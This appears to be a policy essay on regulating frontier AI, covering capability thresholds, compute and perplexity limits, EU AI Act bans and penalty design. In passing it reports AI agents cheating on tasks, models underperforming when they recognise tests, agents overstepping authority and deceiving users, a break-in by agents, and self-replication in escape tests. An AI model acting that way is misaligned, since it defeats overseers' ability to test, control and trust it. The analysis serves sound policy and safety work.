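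A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's, but they often won't be. A harmless model that writes convincing nonsense about chemistry may appear dangerous on two multiple-choice tests for the same reason, so the second test should be of a different kind, such as a laboratory trial with beginners.

The third row shows that using a compute trigger as a first filter makes a positive test result more informative, because the models that reach the test are more likely to be dangerous.

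The last row reflects the weaknesses of evaluations discussed earlier. If a dangerous model recognises a test and underperforms, it can pass without being flagged, which makes the flagged group less dangerous on average and the unflagged group more dangerous. To catch these models, the regulator would have to retest some that passed, because extra tests for flagged models would miss them.

### Taking an ability out

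Developers can partly control whether a model crosses a capability threshold. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent.

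The filtering doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This is probably because hacking draws on general skills, such as reading code and finding mistakes in it, that Moonshot had good reason to keep. A developer can probably remove a narrow body of knowledge, such as the recipe for a toxin, more cleanly than an ability that overlaps with ordinary programming.

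The legal effect of the filtering would depend on where the threshold was set. At 85 per cent, the filtered model would be legal and the unfiltered one would not, although both could complete most of the tasks. Both models would be illegal if the threshold were 50 per cent, and Moonshot would have had less reason to filter. A legislature that wants to reward such efforts could impose lighter duties on models with lower scores instead of relying on a single threshold.

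Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power could train it on the material Moonshot left out. A regulator who wanted to know how much the release added to people's ability to hack should therefore test a retrained copy as well as the original.

### A line that everyone soon passes

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures general progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

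If that rate continued, the best models would pass a threshold of 100 hours in about seven months and one of 1,000 hours in about 19 months, so they would pass a threshold ten times higher only about a year later.

Unlike a compute limit, a good capability threshold stays connected to the harm, because a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent will still be able to do so in 2030. But the number of models that cross the threshold will change. A rule that applied to two companies when Parliament passed it may apply to 50 a few years later. The regulator will then need more staff if the rule imposes duties. A rule that forbids the models will gradually become a ban on most of the industry's new products, so the legislature should decide in advance whether it wants that.

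A legislature has good reason to raise a threshold when there is evidence that defences have improved, but not simply because many companies have reached it.

Measuring the ability also becomes harder as models improve. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the new estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests had too few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the others.

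No court would convict a driver on a breath test with the same proportional uncertainty, which would report 80 milligrams when the true level might be anywhere from 35 to 440. METR's harder tasks should reduce the problem for a while, but they also make comparison difficult. The 27 hours reported in November is close to Cotra's original guess but comes from a different set of tasks, so the match is weak evidence that the guess was right. A law that used time horizons would have to specify the tasks as well as the number, and let an agency replace the tasks when they became too easy.

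### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the American government stopped the release of two models without pointing to any published threshold. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

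The public learned the government's reasons gradually. *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Daring Fireball, 2026) quoted Anthropic's statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Reuters then obtained the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) relayed Reuters' report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. The letter relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (Cyber Security News).

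A senior official gave another reason in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blaming Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities in Fable 5. The two reasons are compatible, but Lutnick's was about who might use the models, while the official's was about how Anthropic had behaved. Neither of them gave a test score that another company could compare with its own.

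The department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the models returned the next day. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, takes the reversal as a sign that the government could not sustain the restriction while similar abilities were available elsewhere. The reversal may equally be a sign that the restriction worked, because Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

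In this episode, discretion let the government act within days on what it thought was a new danger, and no legislature could have written a threshold for that particular weakness beforehand. But Anthropic could not have known what it had to avoid, and its rivals learned very little about how their own models would be treated. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the wider arrangement as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement. In October the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

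Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so. Still, a published threshold with a separate emergency power would meet most of its request if emergency orders expired quickly and the government had to show a judge its evidence, privately if necessary.

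### Limiting how well a model predicts text

Specific thresholds can miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a more general limit. Before developers teach a model to answer questions or write software, they train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining. Pachocki therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text they have not seen.

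To calculate it, a tester looks at the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For *N* tokens,

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = *e*^loss

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so under a limit, developers would have to keep perplexity at or above a stated number.

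Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, built a broader proposal around this measure in *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published on 30 November. Laboratories would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

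Perplexity has two advantages over training compute as a basis for limits. It improves when a developer finds a more efficient method, so a laboratory cannot avoid the limit by getting better results from fewer operations. A developer can also measure it repeatedly during training and stop before reaching the limit.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it does not affect the pretraining loss.

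OpenAI's models support the first objection. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) observes that OpenAI's graph also showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score on that graph would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

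Gaming a limit on perplexity can be very simple. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it would pass any limit, however capable it was. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

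Even honestly reported scores can mislead, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 3,000. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has an average loss of 3 per token and a perplexity of about 20, while one that uses 1,500 shorter tokens has an average loss of 2 and a perplexity of about 7. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could put together such a text fairly easily.

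Larsen and colleagues worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods under the limit without fully using them, so progress could jump if the limit ended or one company broke it. They still support the proposal. A delay is harmful overall only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained, and companies could add limits on research or later training once they had agreed on a first standard. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a limit on perplexity alone would not last.

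As a voluntary agreement for a few months, the proposal needs only to slow the leading laboratories. A law would need more, and perplexity lacks the first part of a capability threshold. Nobody has shown that a particular kind of harm follows once a model's score falls below a given number. thezvi quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Until someone can make such predictions, a legislature could use a low perplexity as a reason to test a model for specific dangers, but it would struggle to justify banning the model on its score alone.

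## Judging bans on what a model does

A capability threshold restricts a model for what it could do, even if it never does it. Some people would rather ban dangerous behaviour. That can mean banning a use, such as making fake nude pictures of a neighbour, or banning systems that do something nobody asked for, such as copying themselves to another computer.

A person can obey a ban on a use of a model by deciding not to use it that way, but a developer can't obey a ban on what her model does just by deciding to. The model may still do the banned thing one time in a thousand after she has tried everything she knows to prevent it.

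### The uses that Article 5 forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI throughout the EU. The eight original bans, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, have applied since 2 February 2025. They differ a good deal in how much harm an authority has to show.

| Forbidden use | Harm the authority must show | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
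| Manipulating or deceiving people | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | None |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely | None |
| Scoring people on their behaviour or character | Unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment | None |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from a profile alone | None | Supporting a human assessment based on facts |
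| Untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases | None | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | None | Medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring race, beliefs or sexual orientation from biometric data | None | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Identifying people in public in real time for law enforcement | None | Finding missing people, stopping imminent threats, locating serious suspects |

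*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a scholarly chapter, distinguishes absolute prohibitions from relative ones. The ban on real-time identification is relative because police may use such identification under stated conditions, while the scraping ban has no such conditions.

Suppose a chatbot poses as a bank employee and persuades a pensioner to move his savings into a worthless fund. Under the manipulation clause, an authority would have to show that the deception appreciably impaired his ability to make an informed decision, that he would not otherwise have moved the money, and that the move caused him significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Per se limits are meant to avoid this kind of case-by-case proof.

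The clause needs the harm requirement because "manipulative" is vague. A fitness app that flatters its owner into going for a run may well be manipulative, but few people would want to fine its maker. The clause on exploiting vulnerabilities needs the requirement too. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a toy that encourages children to try challenges likely to injure them. A toy that used the same tricks to get children to brush their teeth would be legal because it wouldn't meet the harm requirement.

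The scraping ban describes the forbidden conduct precisely enough to apply without this help. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an authority must show four things: that someone sold, supplied or used an AI system, that the system creates or expands a facial recognition database, that it gathers images without targeting particular people, and that the images come from the internet or CCTV. The ban applies even if nobody has searched the database, as long as someone could use it for facial recognition.

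Most of the harm that worried the legislators is indirect. A face in a database harms no one until somebody searches for it, and adding one face to a collection of billions makes little difference. The Act's preamble refers to a feeling of mass surveillance and to gross violations of fundamental rights that can follow. The collector also arguably wrongs people immediately, by taking away their anonymity without asking. Under the European Commission's guidelines, posting a photograph on social media does not amount to consent.

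Past cases also support a fixed rule here. Before the ban, data protection authorities judged the scraping company Clearview AI under the EU's general privacy law. Italy and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30 million in 2024. When separate investigations keep reaching the same conclusion, a legislature loses little accuracy by making that conclusion a rule.

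The rule has some odd boundaries, as precise rules tend to. It does not cover voice recordings or scraping by ordinary software without AI, although the privacy law still applies to both. It also does not seem to stop police from using databases built before the ban. But a historian who scraped thousands of crowd photographs to build a searchable archive of faces would apparently break it, even if her project were harmless.

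### Why fake nudes need no proof of harm

On 2 December 2026, an EU ban began to apply to AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, often called "nudification" apps, and to systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban followed an outcry over nudes made by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026).

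If a man uses such an app to make a realistic nude picture of a colleague but keeps it to himself, and she never finds out, she suffers no distress and her reputation is intact. Most people would still say that he has wronged her, because he made a decision about her body that was hers to make. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, likewise describes non-consensual intimate material as something that "constitutes sexual violence and abuse", not merely as something that might lead to abuse.

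The rule on consent fits this reading. If the colleague had freely and explicitly agreed, the same picture from the same app would be legal, even though it could leak just as easily. Her agreement removes the wrong but leaves much of the risk. Drink-driving laws work differently, since a pedestrian's consent would not make it legal to drive drunk.

So the legislature could justify restricting the man without the indirect route. His conduct wrongs a particular person, and on Feinberg's definition it also harms her if losing control over her own intimate image sets back her interests. The preamble mentions lasting psychological damage and large-scale abuse, which help explain why the EU acted so urgently, but an authority does not have to prove them in each case.

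The argument works less well for the other half of the ban. A wholly synthetic abuse image may show a child who does not exist, in which case making it wrongs no identifiable child. The preamble instead says that such material risks normalising and perpetuating sexual violence against children. This harm is remote because it depends on what viewers go on to do. It may be sufficient grounds for a ban, given how grave it is, but that is a different argument. A legislator should be able to identify the person wronged before calling any other use of AI "wrong in itself".

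### The maker of the app

A company that supplies an image generator does not itself make the pictures, so the law needs a further reason to restrict the company. The amended Article 5, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids supplying a system in two situations. In the first, the system is intended to make the forbidden material, which puts it in the same category as the flamethrower in Simester and von Hirsch's test. In the second, the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant modification, and its provider has not installed "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

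A general image generator with good filters is therefore legal even if a determined user sometimes defeats them. Governments wanted this, and a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026) recorded agreement on framing the bans narrowly so that they would not capture harmless systems. The final text excludes cartoons, virtual fitting rooms that expose nothing, and edits that only brighten an existing picture. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make forbidden material, so generating an image by accident does not break it.

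The ban on purpose-built apps is close to a per se limit, but the rule for general systems is a standard, because someone must judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Companies already face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, so for at least some weeks they will have to guess at part of what the law requires.

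A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but even a well-justified ban does nothing by itself. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep people from finding the apps. Britain is also using the criminal law, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) guides police on the new offences.

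### Red lines for what systems do by themselves

The current campaign to restrict AI systems' own acts goes back to a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. The resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set out five lines, covering systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their designers and regulators about any of this. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

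Three of the five lines on the list forbid an ability rather than an act. They say no system should "be able to" copy itself, carry out a damaging cyberattack unaided, or consistently mislead its designers. Only the line on power seeking is plainly about what a system does. A rule against the ability to self-copy would be hard to apply, because any AI agent that can operate a computer can copy files, and whether it can copy itself depends largely on whether its developer has secured its weights.

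The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), launched during the UN General Assembly that September, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who later proposed the limit on perplexity. The campaign does not endorse any specific red line. Its website separates lines on uses from lines on behaviours, but defines behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which again confuses what a system does with what it is able to do. *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm* gives self-replication as an example of what an agreement might forbid.

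Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an organiser of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said its aim was to prevent "potentially irreversible risks before they happen", as quoted in HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). Supporters have since tried to make the red lines more specific, although The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) says that its proposals do not represent a full consensus even among the participants. Governments have made less progress. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in 2026, the Secretary-General still spoke of "any future agreement", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

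Some critics think these lines are too modest. If a system were as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, a list of forbidden acts would hardly restrain it, so the line ought to be superintelligence itself. Supporters can reply that a line on self-improvement would stop developers before they got that far. (The proposed American ban on superintelligence attempts both, by adding a list of precursor traits.)

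A more basic difficulty is that laws bind people and companies, not models, so every red line on a model's behaviour has to become a duty for someone. That duty can take several forms. A law against resisting shutdown could forbid a company to train a model that would resist, to release one that has resisted in a test, or to run one without a working off switch. A developer can comply with the last of these through good engineering, but may have no way of knowing whether it has complied with the first.

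### Zero tolerance at 0.8 per cent

The strictest version of such a ban would put a developer in breach if her model did the forbidden thing even once. Suppose the ban is on cheating at tasks, and the best model available cheats in 0.8 per cent of its runs, a second model in 4 per cent and the worst in 60 per cent.

If a model cheats with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in *n* runs is

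1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the best model over 1,000 runs, this is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.97 per cent. The expected number of cheats is eight.

| Chance of cheating in one run | At least once in 100 runs | In 1,000 runs | In a million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 55% | 99.97% | Virtually certain |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | Virtually certain |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |

Even a model 8,000 times more reliable than the best one in this example would probably break a zero-tolerance rule within a million tasks, which is not many for a popular product. Every frontier model that the British government's AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat at times, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, so the problem is not confined to a few careless companies.

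A rule that every model breaks treats a model with a violation rate of 0.8 per cent the same as one with a rate of 60 per cent. It also gives a developer no reason to cut that rate from 4 per cent to 0.8, since she would be in breach either way. A driver can be sure of staying under the alcohol limit by not drinking, but a developer could be sure of obeying this rule only by not releasing a model. The rule would in effect ban frontier AI. A legislature that wants such a ban should say so and defend it against the objections about burden and breadth.

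The calculation depends on the assumption of independence. A model that cheats in an average of 0.8 per cent of runs across 25 equally common scenarios could be cheating in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the others. A company that never gave it that kind of task would see no cheating, while a company that gave it only that kind would see cheating in one run in five. A law based only on the average would treat both companies alike.

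### Rates, corrections and warnings

One way to fix such a ban is to permit the behaviour at a low rate. This rewards improvement, and aviation regulators already work with failure rates. However, an inspector can only estimate the rate from a sample. Suppose the law allows cheating in 1 per cent of runs, and a model fails inspection if it cheats more than ten times in 1,000 runs. A model with a true rate of 0.8 per cent would fail about 18 per cent of the time by chance. One with a true rate of 1.2 per cent would pass about 35 per cent of the time, or about 72 per cent if its developer could take the test three times and submit the best result. With 10,000 runs, a limit of 100 and a single attempt, the first model would fail, and the second would pass, less than 5 per cent of the time.

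More runs would not correct for undetected cheating. The UK AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to read what each model did, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating. If a monitor caught 60 per cent of cheats and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.8 per cent would mean a true rate of about 1.3 per cent. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly warns that its cheating figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A legal limit on cheating would therefore have to specify the monitor as well as the maximum rate.

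A fixed limit on how often models cheat may also allow more harm over time. The British institute warned that more capable models could find ways of cheating that do more damage and are harder to detect, even if they cheated no more often.

Another repair is to add a duty to test and correct. The nudification ban already contains a version of this duty. A provider of a general image generator must have safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden material, and must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The safeguards need not be perfect. Under the preamble, it is enough that they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of the material. For cheating, a similar law could require a developer to run specified tests, investigate the results, and show by a given date that a correction worked.

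This seems the fairest repair, because a competent developer can always comply. But a correction may teach the model to stop cheating only where it is monitored, so an inspector would need to test the model in some scenarios that the developer had never seen.

The law could instead hold a developer liable only if she kept a model in use after learning what it did. The common law long treated dog owners similarly. An owner who knew that her dog was vicious was liable for a bite even if she hadn't been careless. OpenAI had a warning of this sort weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

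A notice rule alone gives developers a reason not to look for misconduct. It also excuses the first incident, which is tolerable when a model has spoiled a test but not when it has copied itself onto computers around the world. Notice also comes too late if the developer has already published the model's weights. A duty to test could give developers notice of ordinary cheating, and they could be held liable if they then did nothing. For irreversible acts, the law has to require precautions in advance, such as isolating the model during testing and keeping its weights under strong security.

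### The danger itself or a sign of it

The right repair also depends on how directly the behaviour causes harm. An agent that deletes a hospital's records has already done damage, while one that looks up the answers to a test has hurt nobody directly but may have shown that it is willing to break rules, which would be dangerous in a hospital.

The British institute defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope of a task or doing something the rules explicitly forbid. This covers a lot of harmless conduct and some that is alarming, and the July 2026 break-in seems to have begun as an attempt to cheat. The same tendency can be trivial or very harmful, depending on what the agent can access.

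METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* records 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR thinks it is well beyond the abilities these agents showed to run a rogue copy that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. For now, the incidents are much better evidence of what to watch for than of an imminent escape.

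Self-replication can be a warning sign or the danger itself, depending on where it happens. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes staged escape scenarios for frontier models. A model that copies itself in such a test gives its developer useful information, but one that copies itself onto a stranger's server may already be out of anyone's control. A law that punished both alike would discourage developers from running such tests. The EU avoided this mistake in its ban on abuse images, because the preamble allows legitimate testing of whether a system complies.

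Punishing developers for a warning sign has another drawback, because they can often remove the sign more easily than the danger. A developer could train a model never to mention avoiding shutdown, and inspectors would lose the warning while the model might be no safer. It is better for a sign to trigger an investigation, tighter limits on what the model can access, or a delay in its release. The law can reserve penalties for developers who hide the sign, ignore it, or deploy the model where the same behaviour would do real damage.

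## Choosing the penalty and the fault to be proved

Suppose a company trains a model above a legal compute limit, and the model turns out to be harmless. The state could fine the company, order it to delete the model, or prosecute the executives who approved the training run. Showing that the limit is justified does not show which of these responses is appropriate, because a conviction condemns people as well as stopping them.

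### Penalties and punishments

Feinberg distinguished punishments from penalties such as parking tickets. Both deprive the offender of something, but a punishment also expresses condemnation. The article *Punishment as Language* quotes his description of punishment as a way of expressing "attitudes of resentment and indignation" on behalf of the authority or the public. Few people think worse of a neighbour who paid £50 for overstaying in a parking bay, but they may well think worse of one whom a court fined £50 for shoplifting.

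The distinction helps explain why people tolerate strict liability (liability without fault) when the sanction is a fine but not when it is prison. According to *The Expressive Theory*, a set of Pomona College course notes, Feinberg also used the distinction to expose governments that punish people under another name to avoid the usual legal safeguards.

Germany tries to keep penalties separate from punishments by treating some violations as regulatory offences, or *Ordnungswidrigkeiten*. Its drink-driving law uses both regulatory offences and crimes. A driver with about 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood commits a regulatory offence, but not a crime, even if she drives perfectly. For a first offence she usually pays €500 and loses her licence for a month. An official imposes the fine, and she can object and have a court hear the case. At a little over twice that level,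 the courts treat every driver as unfit to drive, and she commits a crime under section 316 of the Criminal Code.

Duff and Marshall accept that a regulatory penalty may sometimes be the better choice for breaches of per se limits. But they regard these breaches as public wrongs, so they would rather have a criminal law that can deal suitably with minor wrongs than move those wrongs into a separate system.

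A separate system can also deprive people of protection. In *Öztürk v. Germany* (1984), a driver who had hit a parked car received a regulatory fine of 60 marks, and the authorities billed him for the interpreter at his hearing. The European Court of Human Rights decided that he had faced a criminal charge, even though German law classed the offence as regulatory, so he was entitled to a free interpreter. A company facing a fine of several hundred million euros has at least as strong a claim to a fair hearing, whatever the legislature calls the fine.

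For most limits on AI, regulatory penalties seem the better place to start, because the state mainly wants companies to comply and an accidental breach of a compute limit deserves little condemnation. But a company that deliberately breaks a limit meant to prevent mass deaths deserves more condemnation than a regulatory penalty carries.

### Sentencing a breach as a breach

Duff and Marshall think a driver who is both over the limit and unfit to drive commits two wrongs. The state may convict her of both, but it has to prove each one. In England, driving over the limit takes much less proof than killing someone by careless driving under the influence, and its maximum sentence is six months in prison rather than life.

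Legislators who fear a catastrophe may choose a prison sentence to match it. The proposed American ban on superintelligence, for example, has a maximum prison term of 20 years. If a prosecutor has proved only that a company exceeded the legal limit on computing operations, a judge who sentences its chief executive as though she had nearly killed thousands of people is punishing her for a danger nobody proved.

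Some breaches are much worse than others. Duff and Marshall allow that the wrong may depend on what a regulation is for, so breaking a rule against a grave danger can be worse than breaking a parking rule. A judge can also consider whether the developer broke the limit deliberately, hid the chips or lied to an inspector. A prosecutor can prove these facts without showing that the model was dangerous. A short prison term might therefore fit the worst breaches. If the state wants a much longer term, it should charge the developer with a further offence, such as recklessly endangering the public, and prove that the developer knew of the risk.

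The state can deter a company with billions of dollars at stake by taking away what it hoped to gain, even if a short prison sentence would not. Suppose a forbidden training run costs $140 million and the model would bring in $500 million. A fine of $1 million would leave the company $359 million better off even if the regulator always caught it. An order to delete the model before release would leave it $140 million worse off, without sending anyone to prison.

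### What the developer must have known

The fault element of an offence is what the accused must have known, intended or neglected in order to be guilty. In an offence based on a limit, it matters a great deal whether the fault concerns the danger or the crossing of the limit.

Suppose a law forbids using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including any later training. A company uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run. Another team then uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ to improve the model, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁶.

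| Fault required | Fault about crossing the line | Fault about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| None (strict liability) | The total exceeded the limit | The model was dangerous |
| Negligence | A careful company would have added up the runs | A careful company would have recognised the danger |
| Recklessness | A manager knew the total might exceed the limit and went ahead without a good reason | A manager knew the model might be dangerous and went ahead without a good reason |
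| Knowledge | A manager knew the total would exceed the limit | A manager knew the model was dangerous |

Duff and Marshall think there are good reasons to avoid strict liability even for minor offences, so they would require negligence, recklessness or knowledge about whether the conduct broke the rule. The law could instead require fault about the facts that amount to a breach, such as a driver's speed. A manager who knew the total was 1.05 × 10²⁶ could not then escape liability by saying she thought the legal limit was 10²⁷.

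A sincere belief that the model was safe would also be no defense. If the prosecutor had to prove that the defendant knew of the danger, the court would have to hear the arguments about dangerousness that the limit was meant to make unnecessary.

Those arguments would be hard to win. Sachoulidou explains that a developer may know in general that her system could do damage without foreseeing enough for a court to find that she intended it. Negligence also requires that the person could have foreseen the harm, which is hard to show for a system that keeps learning, while the result of an addition is much easier for a developer to foresee.

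Strict liability gives the state little advantage over a negligence requirement when the rule is a compute limit, because a prosecutor can usually show that a company that exceeded the limit should have tracked its compute use. A negligence requirement would mainly protect defendants with a real excuse, such as a company whose cloud provider gave it false records.

Negligence seems enough for a fine on a company, but prison should require at least recklessness. A law that required actual knowledge would reward companies for keeping managers from seeing the total number of operations. A separate duty to record the operations would help prevent this.

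### Learning about a breach in time

People should be able to find out whether they are about to break a law. A compute limit allows this, since developers can count the planned operations.

A capability threshold is different because a company may not know in advance that its model will cross it. If it were a crime to train a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, a careful company could commit the crime and find out only when it tested the model. A company could also fail to foresee a banned behaviour, since an agent might copy itself for the first time after a year without any sign that it would.

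The legislature can avoid this unfairness by making it an offence to keep or deploy the model once the developer knows it has crossed the threshold. Suppose a test on 10 June shows that it has. The law might give the developer two days to cut off access and tell the regulator, then a month to delete the model or obtain a licence. She would commit an offence only by missing a deadline. Because she can control whether she meets the deadlines, a penalty that would be unfair for the training itself is much easier to justify for missing one.

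Some developers will have had fair notice before training. If a company's own forecast, based on smaller models, gave a 70 per cent chance that the new model would cross the threshold, the company was reckless about crossing it. A law could punish that recklessness, but it would also have to require such forecasts, or companies would stop making them.

Because this offence applies only after notice, it comes too late to prevent irreversible damage during training or testing. To address that danger, the legislature needs a rule that developers can identify in advance, such as a compute limit or a duty to obtain a licence before training. Although compute is a less reliable measure of danger than capability, it is a fairer basis for punishing someone who starts a training run.

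Changing a limit can cause a similar problem. If an agency lowers the limit during a long training run, a company that planned a lawful run may exceed the new limit. The new limit should apply only to runs that start after the agency announces it, unless there is an emergency. In an emergency, the agency could order the company to stop and punish it only if it continued.

### What current laws provide

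Existing laws on frontier AI rely mostly on fines and civil penalties. Two criminal offences are included below for comparison.

| Law | Breach | Maximum sanction | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Forbidden practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Administrative fine |
| EU AI Act | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Administrative fine |
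| California's SB 53 | Duties of large frontier developers | $1 million per violation | Civil penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duties of large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Civil penalty |
| Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Making or possessing tools for creating child sexual abuse images | Five years in prison | Crime |
| England's Road Traffic Act 1988 | Driving over the alcohol limit | Six months in prison and an unlimited fine | Crime |

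The New York figures come from the governor's office, which announced them when she signed the Act in December 2025. The European maximum for forbidden practices comes from the AI Act's penalties chapter, *Chapter XII*. The amending law, as published by the Council of the European Union (2026), did not change that maximum.

The fines for general-purpose models have a fault element much like the one Duff and Marshall recommend. *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" broke the rules, withheld information or refused access to a model. The Commission does not have to show that the model hurt anyone. The provider may respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

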